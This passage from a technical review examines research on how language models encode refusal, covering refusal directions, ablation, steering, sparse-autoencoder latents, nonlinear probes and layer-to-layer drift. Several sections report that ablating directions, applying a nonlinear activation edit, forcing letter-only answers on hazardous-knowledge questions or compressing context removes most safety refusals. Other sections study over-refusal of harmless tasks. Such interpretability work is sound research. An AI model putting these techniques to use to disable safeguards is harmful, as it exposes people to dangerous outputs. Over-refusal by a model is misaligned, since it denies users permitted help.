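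The same comparison includes a much more effective direction, which removed 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. According to the appendix, Qwen's figure comes from 32 refused prompts from a single benchmark, WildGuardMix, and the figures for Llama and Gemma are each the best of five attempts with short questions that the model refuses plainly. However, the paper describes the direction as a mixture drawn from all 11 sets and treats its success as evidence of a shared refusal component. Directions built from equal numbers of prompts from each set removed only 35.0%, 37.9% and 45.8% of refusals on average, so mixing different kinds of refusal does not make a direction effective.

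The failure of the individual directions also doesn't show that each kind of refusal has its own direction. If each kind did, ablating its direction should at least stop refusals of that kind. In Gemma, ablating the hate speech direction removed 0.6% of safety and policy refusals, and ablating the direction from incomplete requests removed no refusals.

Simple geometry can explain why these directions cause refusal but don't remove it. Suppose a model decides whether to refuse from the projection onto a unit direction $e$, and researchers have found a direction $d$ whose cosine with $e$ is $c$. Adding $\alpha d$ raises the projection by $c\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ can make up for a small $c$. Ablation has no such adjustment. If an activation is $Le$, ablating $d$ leaves a projection of

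$$L-c\,(cL)=(1-c^2)L .$$

With $c=0.5$, 75% of the original projection remains, and the model may well still refuse. With $c=0.9$, only 19% remains. So even if there is only one underlying refusal direction, many directions can trigger refusal but few can remove it.

The paper's best evidence for a separate mechanism comes from the WildGuardMix direction. In Gemma, ablating it removed 95.7% of safety and policy refusals but only 25.0% of refusals of unanswerable requests. The gap was smaller in Qwen (92.4% and 75.7%) and Llama (64.5% and 53.3%). Some of the remaining refusals are probably appropriate. For example, a model can't translate a missing attachment, whichever direction the researchers remove. The classifier that scored the replies also counted some requests for clarification as refusals.

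Models can also refuse because a prompt tells them to, and they can do so without depending on the direction that controls their safety refusals. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B harmless questions with an instruction to refuse every request. One direction was enough to control ordinary safety refusals in these models, but ablating it, or up to five directions from the same contrast, did little to reduce the instructed refusals.

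Wang and colleagues also looked for directions specific to instructed refusal by contrasting refusals with helpful replies to the same harmless questions. Even five such directions did not reliably control refusal. Ablating them had little effect on refusals in Llama and made many replies in Qwen incoherent. The researchers infer that this kind of refusal has a richer geometry, but they may have recorded activations at the wrong point. They used the end of the finished reply, where activations may represent the presence of a refusal in the text rather than the decision to refuse.

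### Different directions change the wording

The 11 directions differ most clearly in the reasons the models give for refusing. Joad and colleagues steered the models on 25 harmful prompts that the models already refused, and used a language model to classify the replies. Gemma cited its limitations as an AI in every refusal with the humanizing direction, and safety or ethics in every refusal with the direction from the general set of harmful requests. The effect was weaker in the other models. Safety was still the most common reason in Llama (48%) and Qwen (64%) with the humanizing direction.

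Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a similar effect in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma usually declines questions about its system prompt by describing itself as a language model. For these questions, adding a harmful-request direction raised the frequency of terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same length gave 1.1 to 2.2. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions, so the direction changed the wording much more than the decision. The opposite intervention had a smaller effect, raising the frequency of phrases such as "as an AI" in refusals of harmful requests from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens.

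They also ablated two groups of SAE latents, one associated with harmful requests and one with questions about the model itself. Ablating the first group cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left system prompt refusals at 100%. Ablating the second cut system prompt refusals to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. These results suggest two separate mechanisms, though much of the drop in system prompt refusals came from the model switching from formal refusals to evasive replies, and the experiments used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind.

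Son and colleagues propose that models first commit to refusing through a shared component, and later layers add the reason. In their examples, steering along the part of the knowledge direction that safety refusals don't share made refusals mention missing information. Steering along the corresponding part of the safety direction made them mention safety.

### A shared core and a tail of specific latents

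To explain how different directions can have similar effects, Joad and colleagues broke activations down into SAE latents. For each set of prompts, they ranked latents by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Steering with the average direction of the top ten latents increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while steering with random latents had much weaker effects.

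The researchers then compared the top 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 latents across the 11 sets. They describe a core of latents that all the sets share and a tail of latents that appear in only one or a few, such as those that respond to requests for harassment, crime instructions or audio transcription. On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of core and tail, and adding any of these directions increases refusal through the core, while the tail affects the wording.

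The paper puts the core at 878 to 893 latents, depending on the layer. These figures are too high. A latent in all 11 lists must also be in any two of them, but some pairs share only 787, 767 and 731 latents in the three layers tested. This is still a large overlap, but the length of the lists may inflate it. Khindkar and Povarova note that only about 91 latents are active at a time in one of these SAEs, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that barely distinguish refused from answered requests. Ten of the 11 sets use the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison, which may also inflate the overlap.

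It is also uncertain what the latents represent. GPT-4 labelled them from the prompts that activated them most strongly, so the labels describe requests rather than refusals. It labelled one latent "Malware and doxxing requests" on crime prompts and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" on unsupported ones. Joad and colleagues infer from this that the latent has several meanings, but the labels may differ only because GPT-4 saw different prompts. Ablating the core and the tail separately would test the account directly. If it is correct, ablating the core should reduce every kind of refusal, and ablating the tail should mainly change how refusals are worded.

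### Can one vector repair over-refusal?

Developers want to reduce over-refusal without weakening justified refusals, so it matters whether the two have different directions. In an appendix, Joad and colleagues computed an over-refusal direction by contrasting harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. In Gemma, its cosine with the harmful-refusal direction was about 0.10, compared with 0.77 between repeated estimates of the over-refusal direction. We should expect some difference because the usual contrast also includes harm, but the measured overlap is much smaller than in the three-number model, where the cosine between refusal alone and the usual difference is 0.8.

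Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied harmless tasks that involve alarming text, such as classifying the sentiment of a question about killing someone. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions levelled off well below 1 with depth, and was 0.41 at layer 17. In the middle layers, activations clustered by task. The harmless prompts that the model refused lay among those it answered for the same task, away from the harmful prompts it refused.

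Maskey and colleagues also counted the principal components needed to account for 80% of the variance in activations. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Over-refusals needed substantially more components than harmful refusals throughout the middle layers. The team concludes that over-refusal occupies a higher-dimensional subspace that depends on the task.

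However, the number of components measures how varied the over-refused activations are, not how many directions cause over-refusal. Requests could differ in many ways unrelated to refusal even if a single direction determines whether the model refuses. The sample was also small, with 48 over-refusals from two tasks, sentiment analysis and translation.

A larger experiment with 12 tasks and 233 over-refusals gives a more relevant measure. The researchers computed separate refusal directions for each task and measured how much of each collection a single direction could account for:

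| Model | Over-refusal directions | Harmful-refusal directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

The claim that over-refusal needs many more directions is well supported only for Llama, the one model of the three with a large gap.

In Llama, ablating the harmful-refusal direction reduced over-refusals from 55% to 25%, but also reduced justified refusals from 65% to 20%. Steering that adapts to the task removed all the over-refusals in this test, though justified refusals still fell to 30%. The adaptive method has the advantage of using information about the prompt's task, so its success doesn't by itself show that over-refusal has several directions.

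Ablating a single vector is a poor way to fix over-refusal in both Llama and Gemma-3. In Llama, the over-refusal directions vary so much between tasks that one vector misses much of the over-refusal. In Gemma-3, one vector captures more of it, but the over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions have a cosine of 0.90. By the formula above, ablating the over-refusal direction would leave only 19% of a harmful request's projection onto the harmful-refusal direction, so it would probably remove many justified refusals too.

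## Is any part of refusal encoded nonlinearly?

One vector can miss part of a behaviour, as in Llama's over-refusals. Adding more vectors may not be enough to capture the rest if the model encodes part of refusal in a curved structure. Several researchers have argued that models do this, based on cluster plots, nonlinear classifiers and nonlinear edits to activations.

### A concept that no straight line can separate

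In the earlier ring example, which uses two of a model's activations at some layer, harmless requests lie at $(0,0)$ and harmful ones lie on a circle of radius 5 around it, for example at $(5,0)$, $(0,5)$, $(-5,0)$ and $(0,-5)$. Both groups have a mean of $(0,0)$, so the difference-in-means is zero.

No other weighted sum separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones either. A linear probe gives each request the score $w_1x+w_2y+b$. These scores average $b$ over the four harmful requests, and a harmless request also scores $b$. If the probe flags all four harmful requests, their scores are all positive, so $b$ is positive and the probe flags the harmless requests too.

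The squared radius, $x^2+y^2$, separates the groups because it is 25 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. A probe with squared terms could learn this, and *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) proposes polynomial probes of this kind for safety monitoring.

A later layer can also make the concept linear. An MLP can compute $|x|+|y|$ with only four units that each output $\max(0,\text{input})$. This sum is 0 at the centre and between 5 and 7.1 on the circle. If the MLP writes the sum to a third number, a threshold on that number is enough to detect harm. The concept is then nonlinear at one layer and linear at the next, so anyone claiming that refusal is nonlinear has to name the layer.

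Refusal could be encoded along a curve even if ablating several directions removes it. Suppose requests lie on a circle of radius 5 centred at the origin. Ablating $(1,0)$ moves the request at $(5,0)$ to the centre but leaves the one at $(0,5)$ where it was. Ablating both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ moves every request to the centre, because it erases the plane that contains the circle.

Adding directions is more informative. In this example, adding 5 units in any direction within the plane moves a harmless request onto the circle, so it should cause a refusal. But in Qwen 3 8B, Winninger found that ablating five directions removed most refusals, while adding most of those directions had little effect. A simple circle doesn't fit that result, or the many models in which the difference-in-means is large and controls refusal. Models could still have a nonlinear component in addition to the linear ones.

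### Cluster plots of six small models

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (2025), Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues concluded from activation plots that refusal is nonlinear. They studied six instruction-tuned models with up to about 3 billion parameters and recorded activations at the last token for harmful instructions from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca.

The researchers compressed these activations with three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps only the first few principal components. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together, but may distort larger distances.

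They measured how well harmful and harmless instructions separated after compression with the generalized discrimination value (GDV). It first rescales each of the $D$ remaining axes to a standard deviation of one half. For two groups, it is then

$$\text{GDV}=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\left[\frac{\bar d_{\text{harmful}}+\bar d_{\text{harmless}}}{2}-\bar d_{\text{between}}\right],$$

where the first two terms are the average distances within each group and the last is the average distance between groups. A score of 0 means that the groups overlap completely, and $-1$ means near-perfect clusters. These are the best scores for each model, with the layer in brackets:

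| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B (24 layers) | −0.46 (1) | −0.73 (5) | −0.87 (5) |
| Qwen2 1.5B (28 layers) | −0.44 (4) | −0.71 (2) | −0.89 (18) |
| Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | −0.45 (12) | −0.62 (9) | −0.69 (16) |
| Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) | −0.51 (24) | −0.60 (11) | −0.80 (15) |
| Bloom 560M (24 layers) | −0.41 (5) | −0.60 (23) | −0.65 (22) |
| Bloom 3B (30 layers) | −0.40 (6) | −0.63 (28) | −0.66 (25) |

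The nonlinear methods gave clearer clusters in every model, and Hildebrandt and colleagues infer that refusal is nonlinear and multidimensional. They also saw smaller clusters within the harmful instructions at layer 11 of Qwen2 1.5B, which they suggest could be finer categories of harm. Separate categories would be evidence for several dimensions but not for nonlinearity, since each category could have its own linear direction.

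Under PCA, the way separation changed across layers differed by model family. In the Qwen2 models, separation peaked in the first few layers, and the harmful instructions formed a compact cluster in later layers. In the Bloom models, separation peaked at layers 5 and 6 and then weakened. In the Llama models, separation grew gradually and peaked at least three quarters of the way through the layers.

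It is unclear how much these patterns reveal about refusal. In the Bloom models, t-SNE and UMAP show the clearest separation at layers 22 to 28, where PCA shows weaker separation, so the pattern depends partly on the method. The instructions are also labeled by dataset, not by whether the model refused them. Activations after one layer probably reflect little more than the words in the prompt, which differ greatly between AdvBench and Alpaca. *Question, Then Affirm* also found that different kinds of prompt were separable from layer 1, many layers before any direction predicted refusal well.

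### Why clearer clusters don't imply nonlinear encoding

The GDV puts PCA at a disadvantage because rotating the plot changes the score. In a two-dimensional plot with one tight cluster around $(-1,0)$ and another around $(1,0)$, the horizontal axis separates the clusters perfectly, and the vertical axis contains only a little random scatter. Rescaling stretches this scatter until it has the same standard deviation as the horizontal axis. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the score is about $-0.45$.

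If we rotate the same plot by 45 degrees, both axes separate the clusters, rescaling no longer magnifies the scatter, and the score is close to $-1$. PCA can't produce this arrangement, because its axes are always uncorrelated, and two axes that both separate the groups perfectly would be correlated. The axes of t-SNE and UMAP can be correlated. For a two-dimensional plot, PCA scores of $-0.40$ to $-0.51$ are therefore about what we would expect if a straight line separated the groups almost perfectly.

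PCA is also a poor stand-in for linear methods in general, because it chooses directions by how much the activations vary, without using the labels. If topic and length cause most of the variation, the first two components will reflect topic and length. Keeping only those components will discard a lower-variance direction that a linear probe would find, even if that direction separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly.

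Nonlinear plots can also exaggerate clusters, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, demonstrate. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$, t-SNE first computes how strongly point $i$ treats point $j$ as a neighbour:

$$P_{j\mid i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)},$$

where $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the factor cancels and the plot stays the same.

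Bergam and colleagues prove that any well-clustered t-SNE plot could also have come from data with arbitrarily weak separation between clusters. For example, suppose points are 1 unit apart within a group and 3 units apart between groups, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 to both squared distances gives distances of 10.05 and 10.44. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot. They prove this only for t-SNE, but cite evidence from genomics that UMAP also misrepresents clusters.

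This matters for activations because independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. The method can therefore remove much of the noise from a plot even when the data has no curvature. Two round clouds of points on either side of a flat boundary would appear as two clean clusters, even though the difference between them is entirely linear.

### Comparing probes on the full activations

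A better test than looking at plots is to fit a linear probe and a nonlinear probe to the same full activations, then compare their accuracy on requests that neither has seen. The requests must be unseen because, in a space of $d$ dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ points unless the points lie in a special arrangement. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred requests, perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore not evidence that refusal is encoded linearly.

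Cao and colleagues ran the linear half of this test on their eight chat models before fine-tuning them. They fitted linear probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and tested them on 288 of each. The AUC was at least 0.998 at the request's last token and 1.000 at the prompt's last token. It was still at least 0.999 on 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with equal word counts, so the probes weren't just measuring length.

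Some of these requests came from AdvBench and Alpaca, the datasets that Hildebrandt and colleagues used. A nonlinear probe could hardly do better on such data. But the models differ. The smallest in Cao and colleagues' study has 8 billion parameters, and small models may organise activations differently. The linear probes also did considerably worse on requests from new sources, with AUCs as low as 0.67 on the hardest comparison. A nonlinear probe might do better on those requests, but Cao and colleagues don't report comparing the two kinds of probe there.

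Their nonlinear probe had a clear advantage only with fine-tuning, and only at the end of the prompt. As explained earlier, a shift in a linear direction could account for this advantage.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tried to predict from a prompt's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed. They collected 10,800 attempts using 35 methods and trained linear and nonlinear probes on five models. The probes were more than 80% accurate in three models and at least 70% in the other two, and the nonlinear ones were only modestly better. Using a small nonlinear probe to guide changes to activations shifted compliance more than using a linear one. Kirch and colleagues conclude that models encode the relevant features nonlinearly, and Hildebrandt and colleagues cite this work as support for their own conclusion.

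Another possible explanation is that mixing different kinds of jailbreak favours a nonlinear probe, even if success within each kind depends on a linear feature. When Kirch and colleagues left one jailbreak method out of training, average accuracy on it was usually below 70% and often worse than guessing, so a feature that accompanies success in one kind of jailbreak may accompany failure in another. A nonlinear probe can weight such a feature differently for each kind, whereas a linear probe must use the same weights for all of them. The main probes also used activations averaged across all layers, so the results don't establish nonlinear encoding at any particular layer.

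### A nonlinear edit compared with a linear one

Kim made a more controlled comparison by editing activations. Each edit changes one coordinate of an invertible map, as described earlier. Kim fitted a nonlinear map and a linear map with the same objective, and applied each to one token at one layer.

The outcome measure was StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores answers to 313 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score requires a meaningful answer, so avoiding stock refusal phrases isn't enough.

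| Edit | Where | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear map | One site | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Linear map, same objective | One site | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Shifts along difference-in-means directions | Many sites | 0.69 | 0.42 |

In both models, changing one nonlinear coordinate at one site removed most refusals, while changing one linear coordinate at the same site did almost nothing. Neither the objective nor the site can explain this gap between the first two rows.

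But this doesn't show that controlling refusal requires a nonlinear edit. Kim also tested linear methods, including adding the difference-in-means vector, and describes their scores as comparable to the nonlinear map's. The linear methods change activations at many more sites. Kim emphasises that the nonlinear edit was more than 100 times smaller in total, and infers that it captures the refusal feature more precisely.

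Dividing the total by the number of sites gives a different picture. In Llama 3 8B, adding the difference-in-means vector changed activations by a total of 1,816 units over an average of 572 sites:

$$\frac{1{,}816}{572}\approx 3.2 \text{ units per site}.$$

The nonlinear edit changed its single site by 3.5 units, slightly more than the ordinary edit changed each of its sites. Its total is smaller only because it edits fewer sites. The ordinary edit's 572 sites include the tokens of the reply, so longer replies raise its total. Ablation changes each site much less, by about 0.05 units, but it edits nearly 55,000 sites. Total size mostly reflects how many sites a method edits, and is a poor measure of how precisely the method isolates refusal.

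Curvature is only one possible explanation for the linear map's failure at one site. Changing one coordinate of a linear map moves every activation along parallel lines, whereas with a nonlinear map the direction can differ between prompts. In the circle example, a map that uses the radius as its coordinate could shrink the radius from 5 to 1. This moves the request at $(5,0)$ by $(-4,0)$ and the one at $(0,5)$ by $(0,-4)$. A linear map would need to change two coordinates to produce both movements.

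Kim's comparison is strong evidence that one fixed direction at this site is not enough, but it doesn't show that the structure is curved. The nonlinear map might succeed because it can combine several linear directions in a single coordinate. Kim could test this by repeating the experiment at the same site with a linear map and changing several coordinates. If five linear coordinates matched the nonlinear map, there would be little reason left to think the structure is curved.

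Two other studies give further reason to run this control. Winninger's classifier is also nonlinear, and Winninger suggests that it may approximate the nonlinear boundary of the refusal cone better than an ordinary probe does, but all of Winninger's edits were linear and so did not test this. Wang and colleagues could not reliably control instructed refusals with five directions. Those refusals might involve curved structure, but Wang and colleagues tested only linear subspaces.

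### Can a flexible map find structure that isn't there?

When an experiment transforms a model's activations, its success reveals less about the model the more flexible the transformation is. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study experiments that transform activations, replace some of the resulting coordinates with their values from another input, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They prove that if the transformation can be arbitrarily complex, some transformation will make almost any algorithm appear to fit any network that solves the task.

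The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible output can be reached from each layer. It works because, when each input has its own activation, a sufficiently complex map can act as a lookup table that identifies the input and assigns whatever value the algorithm requires. The map then contains the algorithm's steps, so the network doesn't have to carry them out.

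Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With nonlinear maps, a proposed algorithm for this task fit even untrained models with random weights almost perfectly. Nonlinear maps could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. In the largest model, the fit with linear maps followed the model's actual ability more closely and became nearly perfect only after full training.

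Kim's map is also nonlinear and invertible, so this objection applies to the refusal results. In response, Kim repeated the experiment at different layers. The nonlinear edit was largely ineffective at early layers, worked best at middle layers and became less effective at later ones. If the map were flexible enough to control refusal anywhere, the layer should not have mattered. Kim concludes that the map captures a nonlinear refusal feature that is mainly in the middle layers.

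The sweep shows that the map has limits, but there is another possible explanation for the pattern. At early layers, the chosen token may not yet contain enough information about the request. At late layers, too little computation may remain for a change at one token to affect the whole reply. A flexible map would then work best at middle layers whether or not the model encodes refusal nonlinearly there.

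The refusal map's generalisation to new data is a more convincing reply. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that weren't in the training data, the maps failed, as we would expect if they had memorised their inputs. Kim fitted the refusal map on harmful prompts from one benchmark, SALAD-Bench, and tested it on those from another, StrongREJECT. Unless the two benchmarks share many prompts, the map must have learned something that applies beyond its training examples.

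Even a map that generalises might create a new route to compliance instead of using the model's own representation of refusal. Sutter and colleagues also note that some of their maps worked on unseen inputs, including in networks with random weights. One could test for this by fitting the same kind of map to an arbitrary division of prompts, unrelated to refusal, and checking whether it controls the model's behaviour on new prompts about as well. If it did, Kim's high scores would be evidence of the map's flexibility rather than of a nonlinear refusal feature.

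## Does the direction stay the same across layers, tokens and conversations?

Kim's nonlinear edit worked best at middle layers. Researchers extracted almost every direction described so far from a single layer and token that they chose. Many experiments, including the original ablation tests, then use the direction at other layers and tokens, which makes sense only if it plays roughly the same role there.

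### Why a direction can carry over, and why it may not

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages in the three-number model differ by $(3,4,0)$ at one layer. If the next few layers add nothing related to harm, the difference stays the same and one direction works at all of them.

Now suppose a later layer responds to harm by adding 12 to the third number. The difference becomes $(3,4,12)$, which has length 13, and its cosine with the old difference is

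$$\frac{3\cdot 3+4\cdot 4+0\cdot 12}{5\cdot 13}=\frac{25}{65}\approx 0.38 .$$

By this measure the direction has changed a lot. Yet the old direction still separates the two averages by 5 units, so a probe along it works exactly as well as before. Ablating the old direction only after the later layer leaves $(0,0,12)$, which is most of the difference, but ablating it before that layer might prevent the layer from adding the 12. So we can't tell from a low cosine between layers whether a direction will fail at other layers.

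*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) measures this kind of drift for mathematical concepts in four models. A concept's vectors at adjacent layers have a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90. After four layers, the measured cosine is 0.58 to 0.79, compared with about $0.89^4\approx 0.63$ if each layer changed the vector independently. Artificial control concepts drift equally fast, so the drift seems to be a general property of the residual stream.

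Much of the change between layers is also the same for every concept. A linear map fitted on three quarters of the concepts predicted the remaining concepts' vectors four layers later with a cosine of 0.79 to 0.91. We would expect this if the coordinates turned a little from layer to layer while the relations between concepts stayed the same. The study used the same texts at every layer, so shared sampling noise may have inflated the fit. It also didn't test refusal, but the method would suit it well. If a map fitted on unrelated concepts carried a refusal direction from layer 12 to layer 20, the low cosine between the two layers would be weak evidence that the model represents refusal differently in them.

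An added vector may also fade in later layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a harm direction at layer 10 of a multilingual model. This boosted refusal words, but the effect faded within about two layers and had disappeared by the output at layer 18. Later layers may have cancelled the vector, or it may have become too small to matter. The change in activations that accompanies refusal in this model grows from a length of 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18. Because activations generally grow with depth, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) divides the difference-in-means at each layer by the average activation length at that layer before comparing layers.

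### How refusal develops through the layers

The difference between harmful and harmless prompts could also change direction because different layers have different functions. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models with their chat versions. They found that early attention layers do the most to make harmful and harmless prompts linearly separable. To measure refusal, they converted activations partway through the model into next-word scores and calculated how much higher refusal words scored than compliance words. In the chat models, MLPs near the end did the most to increase this difference on harmful prompts. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive contributions, compared with 23% in the base models.

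This measure favours late layers, because an early signal that eventually leads to "I cannot" may not resemble those words yet. But Weng and colleagues also found that intervening on attention in earlier layers shifted the refusal score, and that restoring the original MLP outputs in later layers undid much of the shift. If the model represents harm first and refusal later, the difference-in-means direction will reflect mostly harm in early layers and increasingly refusal in later ones. It would then change across layers even if harm and refusal each kept a fixed direction.

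*Question, Then Affirm* found a large gap between the two stages in Qwen3.5-VL-27B, which has 64 layers. It tested the model on 108 propositions, each written as a statement, a question, and a question followed by "Yes". The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions. The three forms are separable from layer 1, but a direction fitted at each layer predicts refusal with an AUC above 0.95 only from layer 31. The AUC reaches 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55.

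Recognising the form alone can't account for these values. At the refusal rates above, ranking all statements above all affirmed questions, and all affirmed questions above all plain questions, would give an AUC of only about 0.65. The relation between form and refusal also changed with depth. From layer 46 onwards, the direction from statement to question had a cosine of about $-0.6$ with the refusal direction.

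The researchers then took 13 cases in which the model refused only the statement. They replaced the activations at the last two tokens of the affirmed question with those from the statement, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the gap between the two prompts' first-token scores this closed:

| Layer | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 1–24 | at most 0.03 |
| 33 | 0.13 |
| 37 | 0.40 |
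| 45 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.80 |
| 51–60 | 0.87–0.89 |

Refusal was readable at around layer 31, but replacing the last two activations there would have changed little. Later layers can still bring in information from earlier tokens, which in this experiment still belonged to the affirmed question.

In very late layers, a direction may affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. Khindkar and Povarova repeated their ablation of harmful-request latents at three layers of Gemma-2-9B and had a language model score compliance from 0 to 5. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. At layer 31, compliance also rose by 0.65 for questions about the model itself, and replies to harmful requests shifted from "I cannot" towards warnings that the request was dangerous. There were at most 20 prompts of each kind, so the differences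 between layers are only suggestive.

### Two small models with different patterns

The direction changes more across layers in some models than in others. In Qwen-1.8B-Chat, the difference-in-means vectors vary across the early layers but point in similar directions from about layer 14 onwards. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the vectors are similar mostly between neighbouring layers, and their cosine similarity falls steadily as the layers get further apart.

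The two models also respond differently to ablation. Ablating the vector from the best single layer gave Qwen a compliance score of about 0.9 out of 1, but gave Llama only 0.25. Ablating the vectors from Llama's three best layers together raised its score to 0.37, while ablating those from all 15 layers tested gave 0.33 and made the replies noticeably less coherent.

The results for the Llama model could mean that refusal is multi-dimensional, or that it lies along a single direction that rotates with depth. Suppose refusal lies along $(1,0,0)$ at one layer and $(0,1,0)$ at the next. It is one-dimensional at each layer, but ablating the same vector at both layers would not remove it from both. Ablating each layer's own vector at that layer would help to distinguish these explanations.

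*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) comes close to this test in the same Llama model, because it applies each layer's direction at its own layer. Subtracting the direction at layer 13 removed refusal, whereas ablating a vector from layer 9 throughout the model produced the low compliance score above. These results could both be correct if the direction rotates between layers, but the two experiments also used different prompts and measures.

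In this model, steering works better at the layers where harmful and harmless prompts separate better, with a correlation of 0.945. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a different result for steering in the image-processing part of a model that takes both pictures and text. At layers 7 to 10, steering could lower the refusal rate from 84% to 6% or raise it to 96%. At layers 18 to 20, it had little effect, even though harmful and harmless inputs were clearly separated along the direction.

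### Tokens before and during the reply

The choice of token can matter as much as the layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, Chua and colleagues found that the cosine between the harm and refusal directions was 0.05 to 0.17 across most layers in the prompt, but 0.42 at layer 12 and 0.69 at layer 27 in the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine in the reply fell from 0.45 to 0.27 between those two layers.

Whether harm and refusal appear to share a direction in Qwen depends on where they are measured. In replies at layer 27, they appear to largely share one in Qwen but not in Llama, while in prompts they appear separate in both models. Qwen's harm direction from the prompt also has a cosine of just 0.31 with the one from the reply at layer 27. Ablating the prompt direction would therefore remove only about a tenth ($0.31^2$) of the reply direction's squared length.

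The information that determines refusal may also be spread over several tokens. Another experiment in *Question, Then Affirm* replaced activations in seven refused statements with those from the matching questions, which the model hadn't refused. At layers 51 to 54, replacing the final token's activation removed four of the seven refusals. Replacing the activations of all 22 tokens from the punctuation mark to the end of the prompt removed all seven, and replacing the punctuation mark's alone removed none. A projection at the last token therefore captures only part of what determined refusal in these cases.

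In six Qwen models that reason before answering, Weng and colleagues could detect harm throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs added little to the refusal score until just before the visible answer. Averaging over tokens could hide this late increase. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computes one direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the entire reasoning text, and the two may represent different things.

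### What happens when the answer must be a letter

Even at a fixed layer and token, the same question can activate the refusal direction more or less strongly depending on its format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tests this with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers also rewrote the questions without answer options and sampled several replies to each from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

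Refusal almost disappeared in the multiple-choice format. The most likely next token was nearly always one of the four answer letters, even for questions the models usually refused in open-ended form. The models were about as accurate on those questions as on ones they never refused, so a lack of knowledge had not caused the refusals.

At layer 11 of Llama, activations on open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. For the multiple-choice versions, it was 0.035 to 0.038, about a third as high and close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The difference in Qwen went the same way but was small and noisy, and the researchers treat it as suggestive.

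The change came from the instruction to reply with only a letter, not from the answer options. With the options present but no instruction about the answer's format, the probability that Llama began with the usual first word of a refusal was about 0.5. Adding this instruction lowered it to about 0.05, whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message. Ablating the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters raised the probability from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while ablating random heads had almost no effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing in Llama, but most of the suppression remained, and the same ablation did not restore refusal in Qwen.

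In this experiment, the projection onto the direction fell when the model stopped refusing, so the direction still agreed with behaviour. It is less clear what happened to the model's judgement of harm. Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions in this same Llama model overlap most around layer 12. A low cosine at layer 11 could therefore mean that the format weakened the harm signal, the refusal signal or both. Repeating the measurement at layer 27, where the two directions are nearly perpendicular, would help show which of these happened.

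*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) uses a system that replaces the text of a prompt with a compressed representation. In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, harmful prompts projected strongly onto a refusal direction before compression. After compression, their projections at most layers resembled those of prompts the models answer. The researchers infer that compression keeps the refusal mechanism from activating. But they fitted the direction only on uncompressed prompts, so they can't rule out that the signal might have moved to another direction. Fitting a new probe on compressed prompts would test this.

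### How a conversation can reverse a reading

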